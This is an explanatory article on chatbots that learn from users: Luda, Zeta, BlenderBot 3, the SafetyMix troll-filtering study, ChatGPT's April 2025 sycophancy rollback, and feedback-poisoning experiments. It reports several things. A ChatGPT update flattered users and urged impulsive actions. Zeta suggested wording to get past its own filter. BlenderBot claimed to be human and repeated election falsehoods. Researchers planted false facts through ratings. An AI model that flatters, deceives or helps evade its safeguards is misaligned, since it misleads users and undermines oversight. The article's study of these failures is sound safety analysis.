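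Users influenced which of the stored sentences Luda sent. Someone who asked leading questions and kept going after a dull answer was more likely to get an offensive one, and might well have called this "training". Their questions would have had no lasting effect on what Luda said to anyone else.

Scatter Lab confused matters by comparing Luda to a child just learning to talk. It promised that in future Luda would judge which answers were suitable "rather than learning from chats unconditionally". "Chats" could mean the KakaoTalk messages or conversations with Luda. Showing that Luda learned hateful language after launch would require an offensive sentence that entered the store from a conversation with the bot. Neither the press reports nor the published accounts of the regulator's findings contain an example, and the regulator traced the store to the two older apps. The claim that Luda learned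 hateful language from its users is therefore unsupported and probably false.

Rolling Lee Luda back to its December release would not have helped, because that version already contained the bad sentences. Banning trolls would have reduced the number of ugly screenshots, but users who asked innocent questions could still have received the same replies. Scatter Lab had to remove the bad sentences from its store of replies or discard the whole store.

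### The privacy penalty

On 15 January, a Scatter Lab official announced that the company would discard both the reply store and the trained model once the official investigations were over, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. Discarding both is more thorough than deleting offensive sentences, and it was probably the only remedy that could have satisfied people whose private messages were in the store.

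Some of those people were preparing a lawsuit and wanted the deletion delayed so that both collections could be kept as evidence. They feared they would otherwise struggle to prove the harm, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. An operator that has already switched off its bot loses little by keeping a sealed copy of the bad data, and outsiders may need it to establish what went wrong.

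Scatter Lab insisted that nothing in the store could identify anyone, because it had removed identifying details and split the conversations into separate sentences. But Asia Economy reported that phone numbers and addresses had appeared in Luda's replies. Splitting a conversation into sentences doesn't remove an address that appears within one of them. The regulator also found that the company had trained the model without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses.

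On 28 April 2021 the regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) on Scatter Lab for eight violations of privacy law. It ruled that a clause about "new service development" in the older apps' terms did not amount to consent, because users could not have guessed from it that their messages would go into a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also kept data from people who had closed their accounts and collected data on children under 14 without their parents' consent. It had posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, including 22 first names and 34 locations.

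The regulator punished Scatter Lab for how it had obtained and handled the messages, and none of the eight violations concerned hate speech. A company that had obtained proper consent for every sentence could have released an equally bigoted bot without breaking these rules.

On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users in their lawsuit against Scatter Lab and rejected the company's argument that it had disguised their identities well enough, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person ($73 to about $290), and Scatter Lab appealed, according to Lee's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025).

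### The 2022 relaunch and its 99.56%

Scatter Lab relaunched Luda on its own platform on 27 October 2022. Lee reports in the Asia Business Daily article *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that the new version composed its replies with a language model instead of choosing stored ones. Scatter Lab had also replaced the personal information in its training data with pseudonyms.

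The company claimed that the change fundamentally prevented Luda from saying sentences written by humans. That claim is too strong, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text word for word. Still, Luda no longer depended on a store of other people's messages. However, as with XiaoIce's neural network, bad replies became harder to remove.

Scatter Lab also added a model to detect abusive messages from users and introduced penalties for those who sent them. It based these measures on a chatbot ethics checklist it had announced with the science ministry and two other Korean bodies. Some people had come to Luda specifically to harass it, a problem that penalties can address but a better reply model cannot.

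Before the launch, the company tested the new version for about three weeks and checked a random sample of replies. It judged 99.56% of them safe, above the target of 99%. At that rate, a million replies would include 4,400 unsafe ones, compared with 10,000 at the target rate.

Even a low rate can also expose a heavy user to unsafe replies. Some people in the trial had more than 300 exchanges with Luda on their first day. If 0.44% of replies are unsafe and the errors fall at random, someone who receives 300 replies has about a 73% chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply. Errors probably cluster around certain subjects, though, so many users would see none and a few would see a lot.

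Random sampling is the right way to estimate an overall rate because it prevents the company from choosing only replies that make it look good. How much the result proves depends on the sample size, which the article does not give. A company would report 99.56% safe whether it found one unsafe reply in 225 or 44 in 10,000. Within the usual statistical margin of error, the true unsafe rate could be almost 2.5% in the first case, far worse than the target. In the second, it would be between about 0.3% and 0.6%, which comfortably meets the target.

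The company decided what counted as safe, and the article does not give its definition. A reviewer who saw the reply "I really hate them" without the question might think it harmless. A mildly rude remark and a stranger's home address may each count as one unsafe reply. Even a large sample reflects only the people who took part in the trial, most of whom were probably just chatting. It is weak evidence of how the bot would behave if a determined group spent a week trying to break it, which is how Luda's troubles began in 2021.

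An outside reviewer could answer some of these questions with access to the sample and the raters' instructions. Someone would also have to attack the system deliberately and count those failures separately. The 99.56% figure is reasonable evidence that ordinary conversations with the new Luda were mostly safe, but weak evidence of how it would respond to trolls.

### Zeta and the users who keep trying

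By 2024 Scatter Lab had moved its focus from Luda to Zeta, an app popular with teenagers in which users play out stories with characters that they or others have designed. *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (Moon, 2025) reports that the app often shows users two possible replies and asks them to pick one, and that the company keeps retraining its model on these choices.

Zeta therefore learns from its users after launch, as people wrongly believed Luda did. The company can see from users' choices which replies they enjoy, but not which ones are safe. Zeta's product lead told Moon that unpredictability makes the app fun, and unpredictable replies are presumably harder to filter.

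Scatter Lab's lawyer, Ha Joo-young, admitted to Moon that the filters were not perfect and said that no system could be flawless with 2.3 billion conversations a month. She is right that the scale matters. If the 2022 rate of 0.44% applied to that many replies, about ten million a month would be unsafe. But that rate comes from a different product and model, and Zeta's could be much lower or higher.

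In 2026, staff of the South Korean lawmaker Hwang Jung-a tested the filters on Zeta in its "safe mode", which applies the standards used for teenagers' accounts. They found that it could still produce scenes of sexual violence involving characters who were minors. The detection model blocked about 200 replies, but some got through after repeated attempts to evade it, according to 강 (2026), in *AI챗봇 미성년 캐릭터 성폭력 묘사에 필터 우회법까지 제시*, a Korean news report. After one block, the AI suggested wording that could get past the filter. Zeta had 1.48 million monthly users at the end of September, of whom 380,000 were 19 or younger.

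The report does not give the number of harmful replies the filter missed, so the 200 blocks don't show whether the filter was good or bad. They do show why persistence works. Suppose a filter catches 99 of every 100 harmful replies. A user who provokes one harmful reply has a 1% chance of seeing it, but a user who provokes 200 has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. That chance is higher if the user learns from each block, and higher still if the bot offers advice.

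Penalties help because they limit the number of attempts. If the operator ended the conversation after five blocks, the same user's chance would fall to about 5%, even with no improvement to the filter. Scatter Lab responded to the test with penalties of this kind. 강 reports that repeated blocks in the same story now lead first to a warning, then to a pause in the conversation and finally to a reset. The company said it would apply its emergency measures to everyone in safe mode by 18 October 2026. The reset may be the most useful step, because it removes the earlier messages a user has used to gradually steer the character.

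Such penalties make false blocks worse, since a user who accidentally trips the filter several times can lose a long story that contained nothing harmful. If the count applies only within one story, a persistent user can also avoid the penalties fairly easily by starting another. Scatter Lab plans changes for the last quarter of 2026 that don't depend on counting blocks, including a detection model that considers the whole conversation, training the main model to refuse requests for ways around the filter, and monthly exercises in which testers try to break the safeguards.

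## BlenderBot 3: batch training on public conversations, with trolls removed

Meta designed BlenderBot 3, like Zeta, to learn from the people who used it. The company put it on a public website on 5 August 2022, open to adults in the United States. By 2023 it had published the code, the training data, a large collection of users' conversations, and papers on how to learn from the public when some users are trolls. Neither Microsoft nor Scatter Lab released anything comparable about Tay or Luda. BlenderBot 3 is now obsolete, since newer language models are far more capable than the 2022 model Meta built it on, but it remains the best documented learning chatbot of its time.

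Meta involved the public because paying workers for practice conversations is expensive, and the workers talk about whatever they are instructed to. Members of the public talk about what interests them and find faults that nobody thought to test for, but some of them are abusive.

### Batches instead of live updates

Because Meta retrained BlenderBot 3 in batches, talking to it did not immediately change the model. Shuster and colleagues warned that people may use their feedback to teach a chatbot misinformation or abuse, and that detection methods will miss some of this. They concluded that a model trained on such data must not go into service until someone has studied how the training affected its safety; live updates leave no time for such a study.

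A later experiment gives some idea of what Meta avoided. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a small version of BlenderBot 3 on everything users had typed. The share of its replies that an automatic check rated as good fell from 83% to 79%. That is a moderate loss, but the people who typed those messages could not see their effect. With live updates, trolls could have found out the same day which messages worked and sent more of them.

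Batch retraining improves the model slowly. Xu and colleagues trained on conversations from August to November 2022 and described the resulting model in 2023. In the meantime, Meta had to rely on internet search for recent facts and on filters that staff could change without retraining the chatbot.

### One message through the safety system

Before BlenderBot 3 answered a question such as "Who really runs the banks?", it checked the question with a classifier and a list of keywords. The classifier was trained on abusive Wikipedia comments and on deliberately difficult messages written by paid workers. If either check flagged the question, the bot changed the subject to avoid a conversation it might handle badly. A few subjects, such as self-harm and covid, had their own checks and prewritten answers.

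If the question passed, the model decided whether to search the internet or consult its stored notes about the user. If it searched, it wrote a query, picked a passage from the results and used it to draft a reply. The same classifier and keyword list then checked the draft, and the bot changed the subject if either flagged it.

Shuster and colleagues tested the full-size model without these checks, using three automatic tools to look for unsafe replies. At least one tool flagged 1.1% of the replies to safe messages, but 27.8% of the replies to unsafe messages written to provoke the bot.

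The user could click thumbs up or thumbs down on the reply. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The bot then gave a prewritten apology and sometimes asked what it should have said. The complaint went into the data for later training.

Meta had trained the previous version, BlenderBot 2, to avoid unsafe replies itself. It switched to a separate classifier because its tests suggested that this was safer and kept conversations just as engaging. A separate classifier is also easier to fix quickly, since the developer can replace it without changing the chatbot.

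Changing the subject is gentler than Zo's refusals to discuss religion, but a false block still annoys a user who asks a reasonable question and gets a remark about hobbies. Shuster and colleagues admit in the launch post that avoiding sensitive topics can make replies seem off topic. The filter may therefore have caused some of the complaints about off-topic replies, which were about seven times as common as complaints about rude ones in the first trial.

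### The first week

Reporters and other users found replies that got past these checks within a weekend. By Monday 8 August, Bloomberg News (2022) had reported that the bot claimed Donald Trump had won the 2020 election and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) described similar replies. When Thorbecke (2022) talked to the bot for *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, it said that Trump was still president and that there was "definitely a lot of evidence" of a stolen election. It also claimed to be human.

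According to Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Meta cleans up new chatbot*, the bot said it was "not impossible" that Jews control the economy. Correcting the bot did not always help. Popular Science's *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation* reported that when a user pointed out that it had just repeated an antisemitic conspiracy theory, it first responded by asking about Ashkenazi Jews being more intelligent than average.

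That headline blames the users, as many people had done with Tay and Luda. A user could steer a single conversation, but nobody could have taught the bot these opinions over the weekend, because Meta had not yet trained it on those conversations. The opinions must have come from the model as launched or from web pages it found by searching. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, suggested to Thorbecke that the bot named Trump as president because Trump was still in office in most of its training text. This is a plausible reason for naming the wrong president, but less so for the claims of fraud.

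The filters were also poorly suited to catching false claims. On 9 August, the technology writer Gruber (2022) asked the bot who had won the 2020 election, and it answered, "Trump did, but only because of voter fraud." The answer is false but contains no insult, so a classifier trained on abusive comments is unlikely to flag it.

Gruber was astonished that Meta had not taken the bot down. Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, wrote on 8 August that some of the replies were painful to see but that public demonstrations were needed to build robust systems. Meyer (2022) and Input's *Meta stands by its occasionally racist chatbot* reported this defence.

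Like Luda, BlenderBot 3 talked to one person at a time, so Meta could safely wait longer than Microsoft had with Tay. Every user had also ticked a box acknowledging that the bot was likely to make untrue or offensive statements, and promising "not to intentionally trigger the bot to make offensive statements". The promise was unlikely to deter trolls, but other users knew from the warning what to expect.

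Meta corrected some replies while the bot stayed online. Campaign Against Antisemitism reported that by 11 August, the bot answered a question about whether Jews control the economy with "I don’t know much about that, sorry. Tell me about some of your hobbies." The site also reportedly displayed a "sensitive content" message. Meta did not answer the New York Post's request for comment, but the reply looks like the bot's usual change of subject, so Meta had probably updated the keyword list or the classifier. If so, containing this fault took up to six days from launch. A reworded question might still have produced a bad answer.

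### What a flag rate can measure

Pineau supported her defence with figures from users' feedback. The demonstration had already produced 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 bot messages, or nearly 300, as inappropriate. In a smaller trial before the launch, they had flagged 0.16% of the full-size model's 9,197 messages, or about 15. The rate for the version with 3 billion parameters was lower, at 0.04% of 15,088 messages, but Shuster and colleagues warn that the figures for the two versions were collected at different times and may not be comparable.

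All these rates greatly understate the problem. Xu and colleagues later paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to judge a sample of the conversations up to November 2022. The crowdworkers found 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, whereas users had flagged only 0.1%. They also rated 46% of the flagged messages perfectly good. Users therefore flagged at most about one in twenty of the inappropriate messages.

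The rate at which users flag messages is also a poor way to detect trolling, because Meta's rate would barely have changed if trolls had doubled their activity. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's messages in these conversations inappropriate, four times the rate in ordinary ones, but users flagged 0.1% of the bot's messages in both.

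Flags are still a useful source of examples, since someone who reads a few hundred flagged replies will find many real faults. But an operator who wants to know how often its bot misbehaves has to pay people to read a random sample of replies.

### Finding trolls in the training data

Meta planned to train the next model on these conversations, so it needed a way to keep the trolls' contributions out. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called SafetyMix to compare methods for doing this. In SafetyMix, users write short messages and label each one safe or unsafe. A classifier has to learn the difference from these labels, some of which are deliberately wrong.

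Ju and colleagues created imaginary users and assigned each about ten real messages from a set of 30,000 written by paid workers. Half the messages in the set were ordinary and half were deliberately difficult, such as abuse containing no swear words. The researchers knew the correct label for each message, and they falsified the trolls' labels.

Each experiment used 200 training messages from about 20 users. Half the users were helpers, who wrote ordinary messages and labelled them correctly, and the other half were trolls of a single type. Ju and colleagues then tested the classifier on 1,000 new, correctly labelled messages. They gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight in the score, so random guessing would produce 50% error.

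The table shows the error rates Ju and colleagues found. "Best method" is the one that did best against standard trolls, and "perfect removal" means the researchers used their knowledge of the trolls to remove the bad data.

| The other half of the users | What they write | How they label it | No removal | Best method | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpers | Ordinary messages | Correctly | 4% | 5% | 4% |
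| Standard trolls | Ordinary messages | Wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls | Difficult messages | Wrong label 80% of the time | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | Ordinary messages | Random label 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | Both kinds | Always "safe" | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | Both kinds | Always "unsafe" | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | Difficult unsafe messages only | Always "safe" | 21% | 28% | 5% |

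Standard trolls did the most damage. They gave the wrong label to about 40% of the training messages and raised the error from 4% to 31%.

All the removal methods that Ju and colleagues designed depend on *cross-validation*. The software divides the training messages into several groups, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to predict labels for the group left out. It repeats this for each group, so every message gets a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. Where the prediction disagrees with the user's label, the user may be lying. This works as long as most labels are honest, because the classifier mostly learns the pattern in the honest labels.

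The simplest method removes each message whose label disagrees with the prediction, whoever sent it. This reduced the error with standard trolls from 31% to 19%. Keeping the message but reversing its label reduced the error only to 23%, and an older technique that trains on a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own prediction reduced it to 24%.

Judging messages one at a time ignores that trolls tend to be repeat offenders. The second approach therefore counts how often each user disagrees with the predictions and discards everything from users who exceed a limit. On its own, this also gave an error of 23%, which is worse than removing single messages, because even a standard troll labels a fifth of their messages correctly and this approach discards those useful messages too. The best method combines the two approaches by discarding the worst users completely and then removing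 suspicious messages from the users who remain, which reduced the error to 12%.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version that gives each message a trust score and removes the messages that score below a threshold:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here *f* measures how well the user's label fits the prediction. If *p* is the predicted probability that the message is unsafe, *f* equals *p* when the user marked it unsafe and 1 − *p* when the user marked it safe. The second term, *g*, is the average of *f* over the same user's other messages. The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the message itself counts compared with the user's record. (At one point the paper says that α = 0 ignores the user's record. In the formula as printed, α = 1 does that.)

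Suppose a user marks a borderline message as safe, and the classifier gives it a 60% chance of being unsafe, so *f* is 0.4. If the user's other messages average 0.9 and α is 0.5, the score is 0.65, and the message is kept at a threshold of 0.5. If the other messages average 0.2, the score is 0.3 and the message is removed. An honest user can therefore disagree with the classifier occasionally without having the message removed. With standard trolls this method left 15% error, a little more than the best method, but it did no harm when all the users were helpers.

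Against standard trolls, the best method caught 83% of the bad messages, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. Losing the good messages did little harm, since the method raised the error only from 4% to 5% when there were no trolls. A developer can generally filter training data more strictly than live conversation, because wrongly removing a message loses only one training example, while a false block denies a user a proper answer.

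### Why gaslight trolls won

Gaslight trolls write only the difficult kind of unsafe message and mark every one as safe. Against them, the best method had an error rate of 28%, compared with 21% for doing nothing.

Only the trolls write disguised abuse, and they label it safe. Helpers write ordinary messages, so the data contains no correctly labeled examples of disguised abuse. When the software sets aside one group of messages, the classifier learns from the other groups that disguised abuse is safe, so its labels match the trolls' labels. Removing messages one at a time caught only 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of the messages removed came from helpers.

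Losing helpers' messages is especially harmful here because only about a tenth of the original messages were unsafe. The helpers in one experiment therefore probably supplied around ten correctly labelled unsafe messages, compared with about a hundred mislabelled ones from the trolls. A classifier trained on this mixture will tend to predict "safe" for the helpers' few unsafe messages too, and the software may then remove them as suspicious. The best method caught 63% of the trolls' messages, but about a third of the messages it removed came from helpers.

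This explanation does not fit all the results. When the software discarded whole users, it removed 63% of the trolls' messages, as before, and no one else's, yet the error rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues do not explain why. The results may be unstable because each experiment had so few correctly labelled unsafe messages.

The trolls who tagged Wren would be gaslight trolls if they gave a thumbs up to every use of "kettle" as a slur. Nobody else uses the word that way, so no honest ratings would contradict them. More data of the same kind would not help, so the operator would need correct labels from someone it trusts, such as a moderator who has worked out what the word means in those threads.

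Ju and colleagues kept the training sets small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how the methods would perform on a service with millions of messages, and small differences between methods are even less informative. The test also made the severe assumption that half the users were trolls. On the other hand, every troll in the test kept one identity for about ten messages. A real troll who opened a new account after every few ratings would have no record to count against them.

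The researchers also tried the trust score on 527 messages from real users to BlenderBot 3, taken from 81 conversations. These users had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers replaced *f* with the verdict of an existing safety classifier. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the majority decided whether it was troll-like. At several settings of α, the score that included a user's other messages identified troll-like messages more accurately than the classifier alone. This is good evidence that real trolls troll repeatedly, but it does not show that removing them produces a better chatbot. Meta tested that the following year.

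### What BlenderBot 3x learned

Xu and colleagues used the public conversations to train an improved version called BlenderBot 3x. They analysed about 228,000 conversations containing 5.2 million messages, and just over a quarter of the conversations met their definition of adversarial. The crowdworkers judged 10.3% of the users' messages inappropriate but only 1.1% of the bot's, so the researchers trained mainly on the bot's past replies, after sorting the good ones from the bad.

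To do the sorting, they trained a reward model to predict whether people would rate a reply as good. When the model learned only from users' thumbs up and thumbs down, it agreed with the crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. Discarding users whose ratings disagreed too often with cross-validated predictions raised agreement to 82.0%.

This gain is much smaller than those in SafetyMix, probably because people who typed abuse mostly still rated honestly. Even in adversarial conversations, the crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked. Ratings from paid workers helped far more. A reward model trained on about 23,000 of them reached 88.8%, even though users had supplied four times as many ratings. Training on both sources gave 89.2%.

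The reward model then labelled the bot's saved replies as good or bad. Training made the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely, shifting probability from each word of a bad reply to another word the model could have used. For the full-size model, the researchers also removed supposedly good examples from users who had produced unsafe ones. They repeated the cycle three times, labelling the new model's replies in each further round.

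Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original model's replies as good and 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. These figures come from only 213 conversations, all chosen because the messages before the reply were safe. The overall improvement is large enough to believe, but the fall in inappropriate replies probably reflects only a few cases, and the test provides little evidence of how the new model behaves with trolls.

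The general training did not make the model safer, so harmful conversations needed separate treatment. After the general training, a small version of the model gave safe replies 60% of the time in the most adversarial conversations, slightly less often than before. The researchers tried several remedies on this version.

Training the model to avoid its unsafe replies didn't teach it what to write instead, and it often became incoherent. Replacing each unsafe reply in the training data with a stock suggestion to talk about something else made the model almost perfectly safe but almost useless, because it also changed the subject in harmless conversations. The share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 90% to 40%.

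The best remedy combined varied replies that named the sensitive subject with examples of harmless conversations in which the model should not change the subject. It raised the share of safe replies in the most adversarial conversations to 99.6%, while the reward model's rating stayed at 90%. An automatic classifier produced the safety figure, so any unsafe replies it missed were counted as safe. The experiment still shows that a model needs examples of when not to be cautious, or it will itself treat harmless messages as unsafe.

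The researchers also retrained the filter that checked messages in live conversations. Its score on the public conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both misses and false blocks. This comparison is unfair to the old filter, which was running when Meta collected the conversations and had therefore already missed every unsafe reply that reached a user. On a separate set of deliberately difficult messages, the filter's score fell from 86 to 79 after retraining.

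BlenderBot 3x still made mistakes, but most were nonsensical or off-topic replies rather than offensive ones. In 957 conversations on the public website, users flagged 0.07% of its messages as inappropriate, down from 0.15% for the original model with the same new filter. They complained more often about nonsense and repetition. The numbers are small, and the flags are as unreliable as they were at the launch.

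The people using the bot had also changed since Meta first tested it. Users before the launch came through a small advertising campaign, were much less hostile, and set off the safety classifier less often. Meta's early figure of 0.16% came from this group. After the news stories and screenshots, many users came to argue about divisive politics or to ask what the bot thought of Facebook and its chief executive.

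## Learning from ratings and posts: ChatGPT's 2025 rollback and two experiments

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it made the chatbot flatter people. A new use of ratings from ordinary users was probably part of the cause. OpenAI reported no attack by trolls, and most of these users had presumably clicked thumbs up on replies they liked.

The updated model showed *sycophancy*, a tendency to please the user rather than give accurate answers or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

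Filters are poorly suited to stopping sycophancy. "Trust your instincts" is fine advice for someone choosing a paint colour but dangerous for someone who has decided to stop taking their medication. A filter that reads the question along with the answer could catch the medication case, but it would pass most sycophantic replies, because encouraging someone is often reasonable. The problem is how often the model does it, which an operator can only see by comparing many replies with those of an earlier model.

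### How ratings can tip the balance

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI retrained in batches. For each update, the developers trained the model on examples of good replies and then used *reinforcement learning*. In this method, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

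The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was sensible, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The result flips once ratings count for more than a third, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either reply. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI's accounts give no weights or scores.)

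The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, so the trouble may have come from combining them. The company found that memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. It called its account an early assessment. The ratings probably contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much.

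### Six days in April

OpenAI reviewed the update before release, a step that live updates would have lacked, and the update passed. The results of automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time and were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this research was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

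OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of people using the old one. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the training had worked, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had trained the model partly to win approval.

Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few people were uneasy. It released the update and later said this was the wrong call.

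The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore took about three days from the start of the release to detect the problem and about five to contain it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a very large number of people probably used the faulty version.

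The prompt change was a good first response because it took effect without any training. But it did not change the model's weights, so the model still had the tendency that the new instructions were meant to suppress. The rollback removed the cause, because the fault had come with a particular release. OpenAI spent a day on the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Switching ChatGPT off would have been faster, but people were using it for much more than personal advice.

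### What OpenAI changed

In its first account, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Any brief trial could plausibly have this weakness. A user may enjoy a compliment but tire of compliments within days, or act on bad advice and regret it a month later, and a thumbs up given at the time would record neither. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

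Simon Willison had called that account "relatively thin" but was much happier with the second. Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality.

In the second account, OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and false statements as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and release some updates first to volunteers willing to give direct feedback. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and list their known limitations.

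The rule about blocking launches matters most, because it directly addresses the decision that went wrong. It is also hard to apply, because experts who talk to a model for days will often find something that feels slightly off, and OpenAI didn't explain how much unease would be enough to block a launch. The sycophancy tests should help by turning a tester's vague impression into a number that staff can compare between versions. OpenAI made these commitments within a week of the rollback, so they are not evidence of how well the new process works.

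In its first account of the rollback, OpenAI also proposed letting users choose between several default personalities and give feedback that directly shapes their own conversations. Feedback limited to one user's conversations can't spread a fault to everyone else, but it could still make the chatbot more sycophantic toward that user, particularly if they reward agreement.

### What one user's ratings can do

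The ratings behind the ChatGPT update came from a very large number of people. Hilel and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied a case in which one ordinary user tries to change what a model tells everyone, using only prompts and ratings.

The researchers retrained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of which came from the attacker. The attacker tried to plant facts about an animal that does not exist. Before the retraining, the model preferred the false answer to a sensible one on 5% of test questions. Afterwards it did so on 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. When the researchers gave the attacker direct access to the training data, the figure was 97%, so the attack was weaker without that access but still far from harmless.

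They also planted false financial news, such as a sudden jump in unemployment, and varied the amount of honest feedback. With 2,000 honest ratings, adding 1,000 from the attacker raised the model's preference for the false stories from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 honest ratings, the same attack raised it from 32% to 73%, so five times as much honest feedback removed only a modest part of the effect. In another test, the attacker supplied 40% of the ratings and trained the model to prefer code with a known security flaw 53% of the time, up from at most 3%.

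A filter would probably not stop any of this, because a sentence about an imaginary jungle animal contains no abuse and a headline about unemployment looks like news. A developer who relied on the general knowledge test would also have approved the release, because the score barely changed.

These results probably overstate the danger to a large commercial service. The main tests measured which of two given answers the model assigned a higher probability, and changing that is easier than getting the model to produce a falsehood on its own. In the current version of the paper, the effect is much weaker when the model answers in its own words or when it is trained on ratings by another common method. A service like ChatGPT can collect far more than 10,000 ratings, and Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already filter them in ways outsiders can't see. The experiments are good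 evidence that this route exists, but they don't show that one person could change ChatGPT.

The researchers did not test any defences. They recommend that developers audit their feedback data, clean it before training and be cautious about using it unfiltered. They contacted the major providers before publication. Meta's method of removing trolls by user might work poorly here, as it did with gaslight trolls, because no honest user has rated replies about the invented animal. Limiting how many ratings one account can contribute on a single subject looks more promising, though an attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts. A developer could also compare the old and new models' answers on subjects that received an unusual number of ratings, since a broad test is unlikely to include them.

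### Training on popular posts

A like on X, similar to a thumbs up, shows what people enjoyed but is little evidence of its quality. Xing and colleagues tested what happens to a model trained on the kind of posts people like most.

The researchers started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and sorted them in two ways. The first used only length and engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while the comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the second, the language model GPT-4o mini labelled posts as junk if they were sensational, misleading or superficial, and as high quality if they were accurate and thoughtful. Three human annotators reached the same verdict on 76% of a sample.

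The researchers trained copies of each of four models, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 1.2 million tokens from each set. They then gave all the copies and the original models the same short training in following instructions. The table gives results for the largest, Meta's Llama 3 8B. Higher scores are better in the first two rows and worse in the last.

| Test | No posts | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | Posts labelled high quality | Posts labelled junk |
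|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, answered step by step (% correct) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding and combining facts in long texts (0–100) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Following harmful instructions (risk, 0–100) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

Short, popular posts did the most damage in every row of the table. In 84% of its failures on the science questions, the model answered without working through the problem first. The researchers think it learned this from the posts, which are short and rarely include reasoning.

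Every set of posts made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions, and the posts labelled high quality had almost exactly as large an effect as the junk. Earlier research had found that even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals, and this looks like another case. Developers who select posts carefully still have to retest the model's safety after training.

Popularity affected the model's reasoning more than length did. When Xing and colleagues sorted posts by popularity alone, training on popular posts left the model nearly 17 points worse at the science questions than training on ignored ones. The gap was 10 points when they sorted by length alone. Length mattered much more for safety. Training on short posts gave a risk score of 89.8, against 61.2 for long ones, while popular posts gave 71.2, against 64.8 for ignored ones. Excluding viral posts from the training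 text might therefore protect a model's reasoning without making it much safer.

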